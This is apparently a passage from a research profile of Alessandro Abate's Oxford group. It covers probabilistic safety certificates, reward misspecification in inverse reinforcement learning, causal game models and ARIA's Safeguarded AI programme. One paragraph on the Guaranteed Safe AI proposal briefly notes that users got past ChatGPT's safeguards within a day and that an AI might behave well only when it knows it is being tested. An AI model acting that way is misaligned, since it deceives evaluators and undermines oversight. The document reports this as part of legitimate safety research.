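In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) train a certificate on recorded runs of a system and bound the probability that the certificate will fail on a new run. The method needs neither a grid nor a solver with access to the system's equations, but it gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof like Fossil's.

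### Certificates for systems with chance

When chance affects a system, a certificate may not fall at every step, but it can still fall on average. A function of the system's state can serve as a certificate if its value is a supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value.

A random walk on the whole numbers moves down by 1 with probability 0.6 and up by 1 with probability 0.4, and stops at 0. Its position falls by 0.2 per step on average and cannot become negative, so it reaches 0 "almost surely" (with probability 1). From position 10, this takes 50 steps on average.

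Abate developed these certificates with Diptarko Roy and Giacobbe, a former postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. By 2024, Giacobbe had moved to the University of Birmingham, and Roy was at Oxford. That year, *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) presented the first certificate of this kind for all omega-regular properties. Earlier ones covered only particular types of property, such as reaching a target or staying safe.

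Any omega-regular property breaks down into conditions of the form "visit A only finitely often, or visit B infinitely often". The 2024 certificate for such a condition is a function that is never negative and that

- falls on average by at least some fixed amount in states of A outside B,
- may rise by up to a fixed amount in states of B,
- does not rise on average anywhere else.

If a run visited A infinitely often but B only finitely often, the function would keep falling with nothing to raise it again, and would eventually drop below zero.

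Suppose the walk jumps back to 5 whenever it reaches 0, and the requirement is to keep returning to 0. Let A be every position and B be 0 alone. The position is then a valid certificate, because it falls by 0.2 on average everywhere except at 0, where it rises by 5. The walk therefore returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1. For more complicated systems, Abate and colleagues use a solver to simultaneously find the certificate, the policy and the set of states that the system can reach. The user must first choose the general form of each, such as piecewise linear.

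Many real systems meet their requirements with high probability but not with certainty. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) handles such systems by adding a second function that bounds the chance of leaving a region. Roy had by then joined Giacobbe in Birmingham.

Suppose the original walk starts at 5 and still stops at 0, but gets stuck forever if it climbs to 15. Let the second function be (2/3)^(15 − x), where x is the position. Its expected value stays the same from one step to the next while the walk is moving, and it equals 1 at position 15. The probability of ever getting stuck is therefore at most the function's starting value, (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. If the walk never reaches 15, the first function shows that it must end at 0. Together, the two functions prove that the walk reaches 0 with probability at least 98.3%. The exact figure is 98.5%,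 and a better second function would prove it.

A month later, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, also described their certificate as the first to bound the probability of any omega-regular property. They build on the 2024 paper but use a different type of automaton, which reduces every requirement to visiting one set of states infinitely often. The controller must sometimes choose the automaton's next move, and if it chooses badly, the proved bound can be zero even when the system usually meets the requirement. Abate and colleagues avoid such choices but may need several certificates instead of one.

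All these methods are sound, which means that if a certificate passes its checks, the property holds. A method is complete if every system with the property has a certificate. The 2024 method is not complete. A version of the walk that steps up or down with equal probability still reaches 0 with probability 1, but the average time it takes is infinite. A function that fell by a fixed amount on average at every step would force that time to be finite, so no such function exists and the method cannot certify this walk.

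In May 2026, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), with two co-authors in Birmingham, closed this gap for systems whose states can be listed one by one, such as positions on the whole numbers. In these systems, every omega-regular property that holds with probability 1 has a certificate. For properties that hold with lower probability, certificates can prove bounds as close to the true value as the user likes. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British funding agency ARIA, supported the work.

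The proof breaks each property into two simpler tasks: staying inside one region, and eventually reaching other regions from which a return to A is not certain. This breakdown also works for continuous states, such as temperatures and speeds. But the complete certificates for the second task, which come from earlier work, exist only for countable states, so a complete method of this kind is still missing for a heater or a drone. Even for countable states, the theorem guarantees only that a certificate exists, and a program may fail to find it.

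## The turn to AI safety and its funding, 2021 to 2026

A certificate proves that a system meets a requirement that someone has written down. If the requirement is wrong, the system may do harm even though the proof is valid. A cleaning robot that provably leaves no dust might throw away the papers on a desk. From 2022, Abate and some members of his group published work on where requirements come from and whether a machine can learn them by watching people. They also studied what happens when several agents pursue different goals.

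### Learning a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward that an agent pursues from its behaviour. One use is to find out what people want without making anyone write it down. The method needs a model of how behaviour depends on goals, and any simple model of people will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors matter. They compared the three standard models:

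- Optimality: the person always takes one of the best actions.
- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes better actions more often. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × value), where a higher β means a more decisive person.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their choices random.

Suppose the better of two options is worth 1 more than the other and the person's β is 1. Under the Boltzmann model, the person chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%. An observer who assumes a β of 2 thinks the person is twice as decisive, and so infers a gap of only 0.5 from the same choices. The observer still ranks the options correctly despite getting the size of the gap wrong, so a machine that maximised the learnt reward would choose the better option.

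Skalse and Abate use two tests of whether a learnt reward is close enough to the true one. The weaker test requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies. The stricter one requires that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't find the best policy and must use another.

Under the stricter test, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, and only if β is the same in every situation. If a person is decisive about food and careless about money, an observer who assumes a single β will overestimate how much they value food relative to money.

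The weaker test allows much more. The Boltzmann model still leads to the correct optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Someone who picks the best of three options 60% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 10% meets this condition. The observer will identify the best option but rank the worst above the middle one.

The optimality model tolerates no error. If two options are equally good and the person always takes the first out of habit, an observer who expects to see every best option chosen will conclude that the second is worse. The causal entropy model keeps the right ranking only if the error is in α. Skalse and Abate place its robustness between that of the other two models.

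All three models fail if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about the effects of actions. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 might choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to them, so they usually take the 1. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99, and knows that the immediate reward is 1, will infer that the later reward is 0.77 instead of 2. A machine that uses this inferred reward and a discount factor of 0.99 would take the 1, although waiting is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.81 under the true reward.

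Skalse and Abate found this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct factor would give nearly correct results, but left that case for later work.

There is no such guarantee. For example, an observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 could explain the same choices by a reward of 39.64 at the start of the wait and −100 at the end, because 39.64 − 100 × 0.91¹⁰ is also 0.70. At the true factor of 0.9, this learnt reward would make waiting worth about 4.8, and so better than taking the 1, which is the better choice under the person's own reward. A learner that prefers simple explanations would avoid such an odd reward, but the observed choices don't rule it out.

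The theorems assume unlimited data and finitely many states and actions, and concern what an observer can guarantee, so an IRL method without a guarantee may still work well on a particular task. But Skalse and Abate show that, even with a correct model of the person, the learnt reward may lead to the wrong policy in a new environment where actions have different effects. According to OXCAV, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI in 2023, when the conference accepted 1,721 of 8,777 submissions.

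Skalse and Abate had suggested measuring how far apart two rewards are, instead of asking only whether they are equivalent. In 2024, they and four colleagues published STARC, a general framework for such measurements, at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The two also published *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) there on their own. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) followed in November and also covers the problem that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. A 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate deals with a limit that better inference can't remove: rewards that score each step separately are poorly suited to some goals, such as those that involve an attitude to risk.

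The group's 2022 paper *All's Well That Ends Well* uses a penalty based on the distance between states to discourage a learning agent from causing side effects while still letting it finish its task. It won a best-paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety that December.

### Causal models of games

A machine with the right goal may still cause trouble among other agents, because they will react to it. Lewis Hammond and James Fox, both then in OXCAV, studied this problem with Abate and Michael Wooldridge, another Oxford computer scientist. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games, which combine game theory with the mathematics of cause and effect.

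A causal game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. It extends an older kind of diagram, which *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with an autonomous taxi. The taxi knows whether it has reached its quota of journeys and decides whether to offer Alice a discount. Alice sees the price, but not the quota, and accepts or refuses. If she refuses while the taxi is below its quota, the taxi incurs a penalty.

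If the taxi offers discounts mainly when it is below its quota, an onlooker who sees a discount can infer that the taxi is probably below quota. If the city orders the taxi to give the discount, the same price is no evidence about the quota. A causal game distinguishes these two cases. It can also handle counterfactual questions, such as whether a lower price would have led Alice to accept a ride she refused.

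The diagram has a second layer for the agents' decision rules. The taxi's best pricing rule depends on its own payoffs and on Alice's rule for accepting. Alice already knows the price when she decides, so her best rule depends only on her own payoffs. If the city raises the penalty, the taxi may offer more discounts, but Alice has no reason to respond differently to a given price. An analyst can work this out from the arrows before adding any numbers.

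Games often have several Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Hammond and colleagues therefore let the analyst ask about all of them at once, such as whether a change would raise the taxi's expected profit in every equilibrium. The answers depend on the analyst drawing the right arrows and knowing how the agents make decisions, which may be the hardest part for a real AI system.

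Fox and colleagues added agents with imperfect memory. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which Alice wins if their coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, and he loses if his two entries disagree. By then, he has forgotten what he submitted.

If Bob always plays heads, Alice can play heads and win. Choosing at random usually solves this problem, but if Bob tosses a fair coin for each entry, his two entries disagree half the time. If Alice plays heads and tails equally often, Bob does better by always playing the same side, which she can then exploit. The game has no Nash equilibrium if Bob must randomise separately at each decision, but it has one if he can toss a coin once before the game and follow the result both times.

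An absent-minded agent can't remember whether it has already made a decision. In a well-known example, a driver passes two exits that look the same to her. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. She earns 1 if she always drives on, but an average of 4/3 if she drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit. Unlike Bob, she gains by randomising afresh at each decision.

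The same problems arise for software that acts only on what it currently observes, and for teams whose members can't communicate freely. In June 2023, the paper won the best-paper award at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Abate is also one of the 17 authors of a proposal to extend verification to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. It would need three components:

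- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects,
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof or probability bound that the AI meets the specification, given the world model.

The thermostat example in the 2006 paper already had all three: a model of the room, a temperature range and a calculation of the probability of staying within it. The difference is that Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification.

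They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely and then become less safe because human drivers start to behave differently around it. An AI system might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that building the world model and defining harm mathematically are both very hard. They suggest using several models and specifications, or probability distributions over them, and accepting an estimated bound on the risk where a proof is not feasible. They also suggest learning specifications, but Skalse and Abate's results give reason for caution about this, at least when the learning is from human behaviour. If the model of the person is wrong, the learnt specification could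 be wrong too, and the verifier would certify the wrong behaviour.

The paper summarises arguments that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Abate is more reserved in his undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks. He calls it "perhaps draconian to think of existential risks as we speak", but adds that engineers and computer scientists should be aware of how far AI might develop and spread. He traces his interest in safety to fields such as aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure. His examples of relevant research include logically-constrained RL and IRL.

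### ARIA and the Erlangen AI Hub

David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, launched ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which uses the paper's three components. Abate leads one of its projects, SAINT (Safe AI ageNTs). ARIA's *Funded projects* listed SAINT and Giacobbe's separate project on supermartingale certificates as active in September 2026. Oxford's Department of Computer Science gives a combined figure of over £1m for SAINT and two other Oxford projects. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, from April 2025, covers ARIA awards for different projects, on business processes and the power grid.

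While SAINT was under way, ARIA dropped its plan to give £18m to a non-profit organisation to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough.

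The £18m went to the tools instead. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, later took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she gave a second reason for the new direction. The original plan was partly meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". She now considers timely international agreement less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

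SAINT belongs to the theory part of the tools area. When Ammann took over ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme announced no changes to contracts, funding or objectives in that area. Dalrymple had aimed the area at the control of physical systems, Abate's speciality, but it now also covers software and hardware. Abate's methods still fit the new plan, since Ammann names Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and supermartingales among the certificates she wants the tools to handle. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

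The Erlangen AI Hub, a network of British universities, also supports Abate. Oxford's Department of Computer Science describes it as one of nine AI hubs funded by EPSRC, which is part of the national funding body UKRI. The hub's *Our research themes* lists Abate as leader of the theme "Understanding Decision-Making". The hub is almost certainly the "UKRI AI Hub project" on which OXCAV employs a postdoctoral researcher.

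### The group in 2026

In April 2026, OXCAV listed Abate, six postdoctoral researchers and 16 doctoral students as current members. One of the postdoctoral researchers works on an ARIA project. At least six of the students have a second supervisor. These supervisors include Wooldridge, Marta Kwiatkowska and Dave Parker in computer science and Kostas Margellos in engineering.

Some entries are out of date, so the real number may be lower. Three students still appear as affiliates of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and another "current" student's entry mentions starting a postdoctoral job in Birmingham. An older version of the list, still online in November 2025, has two postdoctoral researchers, 14 students and no ARIA or UKRI posts.

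Abate's official profile changed later than his research. In December 2025, his University of Oxford profile, *Professor Alessandro Abate*, gave his field of application as cyber-physical systems, meaning machines and infrastructure controlled by computers. By July 2026, the university had added "Safe AI" to that description and put it first in his list of expertise. The profile still listed the same eight selected publications, all from 2021. That month, his profile on the website of Oxford's AI governance initiative still described him as a specialist in verification and control and did not mention AI safety.
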